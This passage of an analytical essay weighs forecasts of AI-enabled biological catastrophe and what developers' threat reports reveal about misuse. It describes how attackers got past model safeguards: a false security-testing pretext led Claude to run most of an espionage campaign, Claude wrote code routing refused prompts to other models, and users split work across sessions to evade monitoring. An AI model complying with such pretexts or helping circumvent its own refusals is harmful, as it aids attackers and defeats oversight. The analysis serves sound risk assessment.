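The 0.3% and 1.5% in the running example come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

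Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then imagined thirteen things that AI models might prove able to do by early 2026, and gave a new estimate for each. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities produced similar rises, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

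Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The Institute reported this in July 2025 in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants had answered some months earlier, so they could not have adjusted their 1.5% forecast to fit o3's result.

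The forecasters' mistake about timing makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. A forecaster who expects a result in the 2030s is probably picturing a model from that decade, which would also be better than o3 at everything else. The 1.5% may be a fair estimate for that model and too high for o3, which technically met the condition but was among the models that gave novices little help in the laboratory.

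The survey's estimate with safeguards is for a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate for that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most capable models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The running example applies the 0.4% to a world in which models only match virologists on a test. This assumes that safeguards would work equally well there.

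The world of 2026 is also less protected than the one the experts imagined, because developers still release capable open-weight models. The experts' estimate for partial safeguards would presumably be between 0.4% and 1.25%.

The forecast is about 2028, so it cannot be tested yet. Even a 2028 without catastrophe would provide little evidence, since at these rates it would take about 91 such years to reach a likelihood ratio of 3.

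### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

After August 2025, the Institute ran another survey, in which 77 people predicted how many novices in the Active Site trial would finish the three core tasks. They made their predictions before anyone outside the trial knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the outcome.

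| | Finish with internet only | Finish with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with so few virologists the comparison is rough. Their result is no reason to ignore experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Neither result shows who is better at judging whether a risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

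Participants in the first survey expected models to reach high test scores later than they did, and participants in the second expected those models to give more practical help than they did. If the first group also assumed that a model able to pass the test could coach a beginner, part of their fivefold rise depended on a link between test scores and practical help that turned out to be weak in mid-2025. That weak link is a better reason than the absence of an attack to think the threshold was too low for those models.

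The second group also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, and their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If someone held the 0.3% estimate as firmly as if they had seen one such catastrophe in 333 years, it would take about 167 more years without one to lower their estimate to 0.2%.

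When this group gave its starting figure, o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. Yet the group's median was 0.3%, the same as the first group had given for the world as they expected it to be. This group may have doubted that the test score mattered, or trusted the safeguards. They were also different people answering a slightly broader question. The published results don't separate these explanations, so the figure can't show whether forecasters thought the threshold too low or the safeguards effective.

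"Human-caused" covers accidents as well as attacks, so it would include an outbreak that escaped from a laboratory even if nobody there had ever used an AI model. If, hypothetically, accidents made up half of the 0.3%, a model that doubled the risk of attack would raise the total only to 0.45%. That 50% rise would understate the increase in the risk of attack.

The most useful answers were about a hypothetical repeat of the study with 2026 models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A forecaster who has given these estimates in advance can't easily dismiss a strong result later as a mere laboratory exercise, or treat a weak one as proof of danger.

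After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 predictions ranged from 6% to 7.5%, so a result of 25% would surprise nearly all the forecasters.

These estimates aren't fully consistent. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, but the risk estimate was 0.7% when forecasters supposed a 25% success rate. One reason may be that they had expected AI to roughly double the success rate, from 12%, while in the hypothetical trial AI multiplied it by five.

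### How far apart the forecasters were

Forecasters disagreed widely around the median. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of participants put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less (one outbreak in 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1% or more (one in a century). Developers would have a strong reason to keep costly protections if they accepted the higher estimate, but little reason if they accepted the lower one.

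Superforecasters and experts had a similar disagreement in the Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and months of argument did not settle it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives their final median forecasts for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this by the end of 2030 at 0.25%, and experts put it at 1.22%. For 2100, the figures were 4% and 10.25%.

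Some of the experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the chance of such a pandemic by 2050 was 8%, but the median biological-risk expert expected no biological weapon attack to kill 100,000 people by then. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with those for particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The expert group had only 14 members at the start and included eight graduate students.

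Evidence seems to have narrowed disagreement more than debate did. After participants in the second survey saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk narrowed notably. They may have been converging on the truth or merely on each other's views, and the survey's design makes it impossible to determine which.

### Attacks that people expected by now

Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism are much older than chatbots. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.)

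In late 2004 and early 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists, and 85 replied. Their median estimates of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" were 10% within five years and 20% within ten, and the averages were 19.7% and 32.6% (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). Lugar thought the answers implied a risk of up to 70% over ten years of an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon the survey covered.

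None of the attacks happened. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, looked back at the survey and judged the experts' predictions poor. That judgment is too harsh for the median expert. Someone who gives an attack a 20% chance also gives an 80% chance of no attack, so a decade without one is only weak evidence against their forecast. It is strong evidence against the forecasts of the four respondents who had put the chance at 97% or more.

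The absence of an attack is stronger evidence against the combined figure than against the median for biology. A 70% chance of some attack implies a 30% chance of none, while a sceptic's estimate of 10% implies a 90% chance of none, so the likelihood ratio of the combined figure to the sceptic's is one third. Booker and colleagues also calculated how likely twenty years without an attack would have been if each expert's five-year estimate had continued to apply. The chance was 52% for an expert who estimated about 15%, and 4% for one who estimated about 55%.

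They noticed an unusual number of answers between 50% and 59%, and suspected that many people had written 50%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. A respondent who meant that would have been badly wrong by the arithmetic despite barely making a prediction.

Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, and he wanted to draw attention to the spread of such weapons. Yet of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing the survey, 105 used it uncritically. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists a news post that misreported the 70% figure, which covered four kinds of weapon, as a 70% chance of *nuclear* terrorism. The survey's median for a nuclear attack by anyone, including governments, was 20%. Readers of the post would have thought the forecast failed much more badly than it did.

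The survey's wording is also open to dispute. The question was about a "major" chemical attack with numerous fatalities, but it didn't define "major" or specify what had to cause the deaths. Booker and colleagues evidently didn't count the Iraqi chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007, whose explosions caused the deaths, but someone defending the experts could count them.

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress went further than Lugar's median expert. It warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. Because the warning was conditional, the quiet years that followed could not refute it. The commission's supporters could say that governments had acted, and its critics could say that the threat had been exaggerated. If the commission had given separate probabilities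 for a world that acted and one that didn't, and defined what counted as acting, the dispute would at least have been narrower. A developer's prediction of harm "without adequate safeguards" has the same problem.

### A bet that depended on where a virus came from

In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* describes the two men waiting, after COVID-19, to learn who had won.

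Nobody disputed that the pandemic had killed enough people to meet the terms of the bet. Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which would make the pandemic a case of bioerror, and Pinker had won if it passed to people from an animal. The period covered by the bet ended with the virus's origin unresolved, and UnHerd reported that the bet remained unsettled. In June 2021, Rees was still considering whether it was time to decide a winner (*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, 2021).

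Small changes in wording would have changed the bet. The 2017 version counted casualties, including people who needed hospital treatment. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes an earlier $1,000 bet by Rees that by the year 2020 a case of bioerror or bioterror would have *killed* a million people. If "by the year 2020" means before the year began, Rees lost wherever the virus came from, because COVID-19 had killed almost nobody by then. If it means by the end of the year, the result depends on the virus's disputed origin.

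It would be a mistake to cite even a win for Rees as evidence that AI will lead to terrorist attacks, because a laboratory accident could also produce a win. The Institute's forecasts for 2028 have the same weakness. A laboratory leak would also fulfill them, and investigators might never agree that one had occurred.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had a partial solution. For laboratory escapes, a panel of experts will estimate the probability that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% probability will count as 0.3 of an event. This method would have let Rees and Pinker divide the stake in 2021. It stops each side from scoring the forecast by its preferred theory, though it doesn't establish where a virus came from.

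### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast of harm needs an event, a time window, a probability and a source for determining whether the event happened. It should also include intermediate signs, meaning observations that would change the probability before any catastrophe. The right-hand column below gives an example of each part. The details are invented, except for the survey's figures.

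| Part | Wording that invites argument | Wording that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Numerous fatalities" | A deliberate release kills at least 100,000 people |
| Window | "By the year 2020" | From 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | More likely than not, unless the world acts | One figure without the new capability, one with it, and one with it and stated safeguards |
| Source of resolution | None | A named panel, whose members each give a probability that the release was deliberate |
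| Intermediate signs | None | A repeat of the laboratory trial: 0.7% if AI raises success from 5% to 25% |

A forecast needs careful reading when it defines catastrophe partly by financial losses. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 risks from AI. The researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and over 20% without existing protections, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a report by the news site Axios. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. AI could cause losses on that scale without killing anyone, by raising the annual cost of cybercrime a fifth above the $500 billion estimated in the first section.

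The death threshold in a forecast also affects how soon the forecast can be tested. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. If attacks were equally likely at any time in that period, the chance of seeing none by December 2026 would be about 60% on the experts' figure and 74% on the superforecasters'. The chance of seeing none by 2050 would be only 3% on the experts' figure. For larger, rarer attacks, even a lifetime without one would be weaker evidence against a forecast.

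Williams proposes asking forecasters about things that happen often enough to check within a few years. Her examples include the share of DNA suppliers that voluntarily screen customers and orders, the number of people graduating in virology, and AI's progress in understanding biology. These forecasts are useful only if forecasters also say how each result would change their estimate of harm. Otherwise people on both sides can find some support for their view in any result.

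A single number also leaves out the forecaster's confidence, which determines how much a year without a catastrophe should change their estimate. Booker and colleagues recommend that forecasters give a range around each probability and explain their reasoning. Righetti, who models the yearly risk as rising from 0.15% to about 1%, notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. When forecasters explain their reasoning, others can find the assumption they disagree about.

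### Counting attempts

Attempts should be more common than catastrophes, so a forecast about attempts can be tested sooner. Suppose one person thinks there are ten serious attempts a year, worldwide, to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and another thinks there are two. They agree in advance on what counts as serious, and they agree that the authorities or developers detect and disclose a fifth of attempts. The first person then expects two disclosed attempts a year, and the second expects 0.4.

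If attempts are independent, the chance of a year with none detected is exp(−2), or 13.5%, for the first person, and exp(−0.4), or 67%, for the second:

**likelihood ratio = exp(−2) / exp(−0.4) = exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.2**

After a year without a detected attempt, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should give the first a probability of about 17%. It would take about 133 years without a catastrophe to lower the probability that the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3% by the same amount, from 50% to about 17%.

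The result depends heavily on the share of attempts that come to light.

| Share detected | Expected detections, if ten attempts or two | Likelihood ratio after a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 2 or 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5 or 1 | 0.02 |

This is why the two people have to fix the share beforehand. Otherwise, after a year with no detections, the first could say that attackers had become better at hiding and that the true share was 4%. The first person's forecast would then give 0.4 expected detections, the same as the second person's at 20%, and the year's result would not help decide between the two forecasts.

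Each detected attempt multiplies the ratio by five, because detections are five times as likely if there are ten attempts a year. One detection in a year brings the ratio back to about 1, which favours neither view. Two detections bring it to about 5 in favour of ten attempts a year, and five bring it to about 630.

Finding no serious attempts would suggest that attackers are rare. It would be evidence against the idea that safeguards had been stopping many such attempts, but it could not show whether anyone who did try would have succeeded with a model's help. To test that, forecasters would need to predict how far attempts get as well as how many there are.

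Some researchers already keep suitable records of attacks in general. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) uses the POICN database, which covers plots, attempted acquisitions and possession of materials as well as use. The database also marks more serious events by fixed criteria, such as at least five casualties. Forecasters could name a database like this as their source, though they would need to add whether an AI model had played a part in each event.

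How strongly real cases favour either forecast depends on which ones count as attempts. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. If all five were serious attempts within one year, they would favour the higher estimate by about 630 to 1. If only one was, they would favour neither estimate. If all five users were researchers getting round a ban on their country, the ratio would still be 0.2, which favours the lower estimate by 5 to 1. The cases also come from one company's users, while both forecasts cover the whole world.

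## Observed misuse: what developers' threat reports show

Companies that run AI models can see attempts at misuse that nobody else can, because the attempts pass through their systems. They publish some of what they find in threat-intelligence reports, which describe accounts they have banned and operations they have disrupted. OpenAI has issued such reports since early 2024, and Anthropic and Google issue them too.

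Anthropic explains in *Threat Intelligence* that its investigators learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, outside partners and public sources. They review the activity, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts. "Disrupted" often means only that the accounts were banned, and doesn't imply that police arrested anyone or that an attack was close.

### Mostly fraud, propaganda and hacking

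OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten cases, including deceptive job offers, comment spam and covert political influence. In August 2025, Anthropic described a romance-scam chatbot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that sold false identities. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, covert influence and one instance of "virtual targeting". None of these cases is about biology or chemistry.

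Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to make tools for attacks, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

In October 2025 OpenAI said that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods and were gaining no new offensive abilities, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That may be changing for hacking. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a working exploit, probably developed with AI's help, for an unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thought its own discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" that. By September, Google was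 describing attackers who let AI agents run parts of live operations, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

Fraud and hacking dominate the reports partly because they are common. A scammer needs only a computer and can target thousands of people in a week. At Righetti's rates, only two or three people a year start trying to make a virus that could cause an epidemic. Even a company that caught them all would have very few to report.

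The skew also means that catching scammers is poor evidence that a developer would catch a would-be biological attacker. A fraud operation leaves a large trail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Even in that case, no single conversation revealed the deception. A careful biologist might leave only a few hundred messages, all of which look like ordinary research.

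### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as a security firm's test of its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

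People cite this case both as proof that safeguards work and as proof that they fail. A false story was enough to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the group, but only after it had broken into some of its targets. Nobody knows how many more it would have broken into if Anthropic had not noticed, or how many it would have broken into with human hackers alone, so the figures don't show how much harm the ban prevented.

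Stopping an attacker partway through an espionage campaign still protects the organisations the attacker hasn't reached. It would help much less against a contagious disease, because one successful attack before the ban could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to detect biological misuse while the attacker is still preparing. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI thinks it can do this, reasoning that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with a model, which gives monitors time to spot a pattern.

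That reasoning holds only if the monitors can tell that the conversations belong together. In several of the weapons cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that users had split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose.

### Rockets

The September report describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

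This case is strong evidence of motive, and the failed test is close to a near miss. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, and Anthropic did not cause the test to fail. If the rocket had flown, the ban would have come too late to affect that weapon.

None of the triggers in the first section's table concerns rockets, so the case is weak evidence about whether those triggers were set correctly. But it shows that some people with hostile aims and engineering skill choose to use a monitored American model, which makes it harder to argue that dangerous people wouldn't use one.

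### Viruses and poisons

Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible biological weapons work on its platform, all involving researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. It believed that no private company had publicly shared such evidence before September 2026. The absence of such cases from earlier reports therefore doesn't show that nobody had attempted this work.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The platform's operator returned within days and changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies'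 more permissive models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after being told that it was meant to reduce excessive refusals.

Another researcher spent several weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which the filters were not designed to cover.

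The bird flu case is the best evidence in these reports that a safeguard reduced dangerous help, because it includes a comparison with the same company's better models, which the filters kept the researcher from using. It does not show that the filters prevented an attack, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* could easily give readers a stronger impression.

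CBRN-3 concerns novices, but these five cases involve working scientists, some with state support and apparently with access to dangerous viruses. They already had the hands-on skill that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. If one of them were working for a hidden weapons programme, the conversations might not reveal it, and the scientist might not know. Anthropic notes that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

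Journalists revealed what is publicly known about these requests to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had found "hundreds" of users asking how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities.

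Refusals can't explain why no catastrophe followed in the cases where ChatGPT answered. Perhaps the users were only curious, wanted to poison just one person, or could not have carried out the instructions. The suspension may also have stopped one of them in time. The first three explanations are more consistent with the view that the threshold was too low than with the view that safeguards worked. But without knowing who the users were, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of them each explanation applies to.

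### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, studied the problem by interviewing 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. She carried out 57 interviews and published the results in July 2026. HSToday describes them in detail in *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

The former members said both factions had set up units to question AI models and pass the answers to commanders. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Trainers linked to Islamic State came to the camps with laptops, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The units used AI to identify captured equipment, plan attacks, improve explosives and review afterwards what had gone wrong. One man told Juelich they had used it to learn how to jump motorcycles over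 the army's trenches, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

Models sometimes refused requests, which the former members regarded as a nuisance that training could overcome. When a company blocked one account, they moved to another. The interviews suggest that the public record had missed most of jihadists' use of AI. Researchers, relying largely on what they could see online, had thought that jihadists were slow to adopt it and used it mainly for propaganda.

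OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the findings in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) by describing their safeguards in general terms. In their printed replies, neither company said whether it had noticed these accounts, so they may have known more than the replies show.

Interviews have weaknesses too. Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember, and some accounts may be second-hand, because most rank-and-file members were not allowed near the tools. Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The accounts mainly cover 2023 and 2024, with one reaching into 2025, so nearly all of the use they describe came before o3 and Claude Opus 4 met the first triggers and before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections. They show that an organised group got round the safeguards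 of that time, which may have improved since.

The study complicates the premise that no one has used AI to cause a mass-casualty event, because former members of Boko Haram say the group used AI to help plan some of its deadly attacks. The premise still holds for catastrophes that a model made possible, which is what the triggers were about, but it would be false if it meant that AI had played no part in any deadly attack.

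The group's use of AI for weapons stayed conventional, although some of the former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties. Refusals probably don't explain this restraint, because the units easily got around refusals about explosives. The history of attackers suggests other reasons, such as the reliability of guns and bombs. If the group decided to pursue mass-casualty weapons, it would already have the accounts, the trainers and the habit of asking AI for help, which is close to what latent danger means.

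### From a banned account to a prevented attack

A ban prevents an attack only if the user meant to attack, would have succeeded with the model's help, and could not get equally good help elsewhere. The expected number of attacks prevented is

**would-be attackers banned × (chance of success with the model − chance of success after the ban)**

A company could truthfully report the same number of disrupted users however many attacks its bans prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it bans 20 people who appear to want to start an epidemic. Each one who is serious would have a 1% chance of success with its model and a 0.2% chance with no AI. If all 20 are serious and the ban leaves them with no AI, it prevents an expected 20 × 0.8%, or 0.16 attacks. If they switch to a competitor's model that gives them a 0.8% chance, it prevents 0.04. If they switch and only 5 of them are serious, it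 prevents 0.01.

Much of the evidence suggests that access to other models weakens bans. OpenAI noted in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told IT Brew (2025) that such users switch to another model after a ban. The operator in the chikungunya case automated the switch. One of the Chinese weapons researchers in Anthropic's report was already running a model on his institution's own network, where no developer could watch or ban him. Bans still delay people, and the substitute may be worse, so a ban usually has some value. How much depends on how far the best model a person has lost surpasses the best one they can still use.

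Even a genuine attempt is weak evidence about whether safeguards worked or the threshold was too low, because people ask for help whether or not a model can give it. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of catching somebody asking for help with a biological weapon in a given year if its model could help, and an 85% chance if it could not. Catching somebody would then raise the probability that the model could help from 50% to about 51% (a likelihood ratio of 1.06). Finding that the person had a working laboratory and lacked only the step that the model refused to explain would be far stronger evidence.

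Disrupted attempts are evidence against one explanation of the quiet period, that nobody is willing to use AI models to cause harm. This evidence is clearest in areas where developers have reported cases, such as hacking and conventional weapons. But no developer has published a case in which it was confident that a capable person wanted to cause an epidemic.

Threat reports can also support latent danger, if monitors miss a large share of serious users. Users who escape notice keep the model's help, so something else must be holding them back: a missing ingredient, a lack of nerve, or the time the work takes. In the last case, the right reading would be that too little time has passed. A company that has caught ten people and missed none could publish the same report as one that has caught ten and missed ninety.

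### Caught out of how many?

None of these reports gives the number of serious attempts, so readers can't work out what share the companies catch or interpret a rise in cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A larger number next quarter could mean more dangerous users, better detection, or a new policy on when to refer cases.

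Anthropic has come closest to a proper count. It examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count helps show how common the alarming cases are, but it covers only one month, one kind of user, and activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

Developers could estimate how many misusers they miss with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company's filters find 40 accounts doing serious weapons work, and outside tips identify 30, including 12 that the filters had already found. The filters caught 12 of those 30, or 40%, so the 40 accounts they found are probably about 40% of a total of 100. Together the two methods found 58, leaving about 42 undetected. This estimate assumes that the methods are independent, but someone who can evade the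 filters may also be good at avoiding tips, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

Threat reports may also make attackers look less competent than they are, because the people who are caught differ from those who are not. Anthropic remarks that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since skilled ones disguise their purpose. An observer who judged the danger from the reported cases could therefore underestimate attackers' chance of success.

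### What companies choose to publish

Companies publish only some of the misuse they catch, and they don't choose those cases at random. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. OpenAI has called its surveillance cases "a selection" and "a limited snapshot". Misuse looks more advanced than it usually is when companies choose the most striking cases, and rarer when they leave out a sensitive subject. OpenAI's February 2026 report contains no case about poisons or biological weapons, although hundreds of users had reportedly been asking ChatGPT about them since the previous summer.

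Developers have reasons to alarm readers as well as to reassure them. Frightening cases show that a company's models are powerful and help it argue for the rules it prefers. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to vetted users, and in the same report it accused Chinese competitors of copying Claude. The cases can also reassure readers, because each ends with a ban and the company appears to be in control. OpenAI claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, but the claim rests on internal data. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm is prevented or caused, because one conversation can help a scammer cheat thousands of people.

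These motives are a reason to trust admissions of failure more than claims of success. Anthropic gained little by revealing that a banned operator was back within days, that Claude had helped build a way around its own refusals, or that the group in Yemen had kept its software. Outsiders can also learn more about the limits of bans from those details than from any count of banned accounts.

### What would count as evidence on mass-casualty risk

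A threat report could help explain the absence of a catastrophe if it contained the information in the table. Anthropic's September report has some of it, including estimates of how much Claude helped and, in the chikungunya case, what happened after the ban.

| A report would have to disclose | Because otherwise |
|---|---|
| Evidence of intent beyond the subject of the questions | A vaccine researcher and an attacker can look the same |
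| The user's training, equipment and materials | Nobody can tell whether the attempt might have succeeded |
| What the model supplied that books and other models would not | The ban may have taken away nothing of value |
| What the user did next | A stopped attacker and a relocated one look the same |
| How many accounts the company examined, and what share of planted test accounts its monitors caught | The number of missed attempts could be anything |
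| The rule for choosing which cases to publish | Readers cannot generalise from the cases |

A company could not publish all this in full. Details of a plot might help another attacker, and naming a scientist who turned out to be innocent could ruin that person's career. The company could instead publish totals and let an independent body check the cases behind them. Rebecca Hersman has proposed a centre where officials with security clearance and representatives of the AI companies would combine what they know. She told the Washington Examiner that the companies see suspicious users, intelligence agencies hold secret reports, and researchers such as Juelich hear from the fighters themselves, but nobody can combine all three kinds of information.

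The companies also cannot find out the most important facts alone. A developer can see what a user typed, but the police can find out whether that user has a laboratory. OpenAI has published only the total number of its referrals. The referrals would be much more informative about mass-casualty risk if the authorities disclosed how many involved biological or chemical weapons, and how many of those led to someone with the materials to make one.

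## Models with weaker safeguards as a natural comparison

If AI companies' safeguards are the reason no catastrophe has happened, harm should appear where people can get the same capability without those safeguards. Open-weight models make it possible to check this, since a developer can't monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers.

Researchers call this comparison a natural experiment because events outside their control have given one group more protection than another, as when some countries spent heavily on fixing the Y2K computer bug and others spent little. The comparison is informative only if the open models are as capable as the protected ones, their safeguards are actually weaker, would-be attackers use them, and an attack has had time to happen.

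### How far behind the open models are

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The gap seems wider for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a week later, so the gap may have narrowed since.

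Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend heavily on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same model only five months behind on short hacking tasks. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may overstate how capable open models are.

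### Which triggers open models have met

A trigger doesn't move when closed models improve, so an open model can meet one while still being months behind.

| Trigger | Closed model | Open-weight models | Testing of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level virology score | April 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by April 2026; GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 52% and 56% on the text questions; experts scored 21% |
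| CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High biological level | May–July 2025, as a precaution | Not established | One small trial of novices' written plans |
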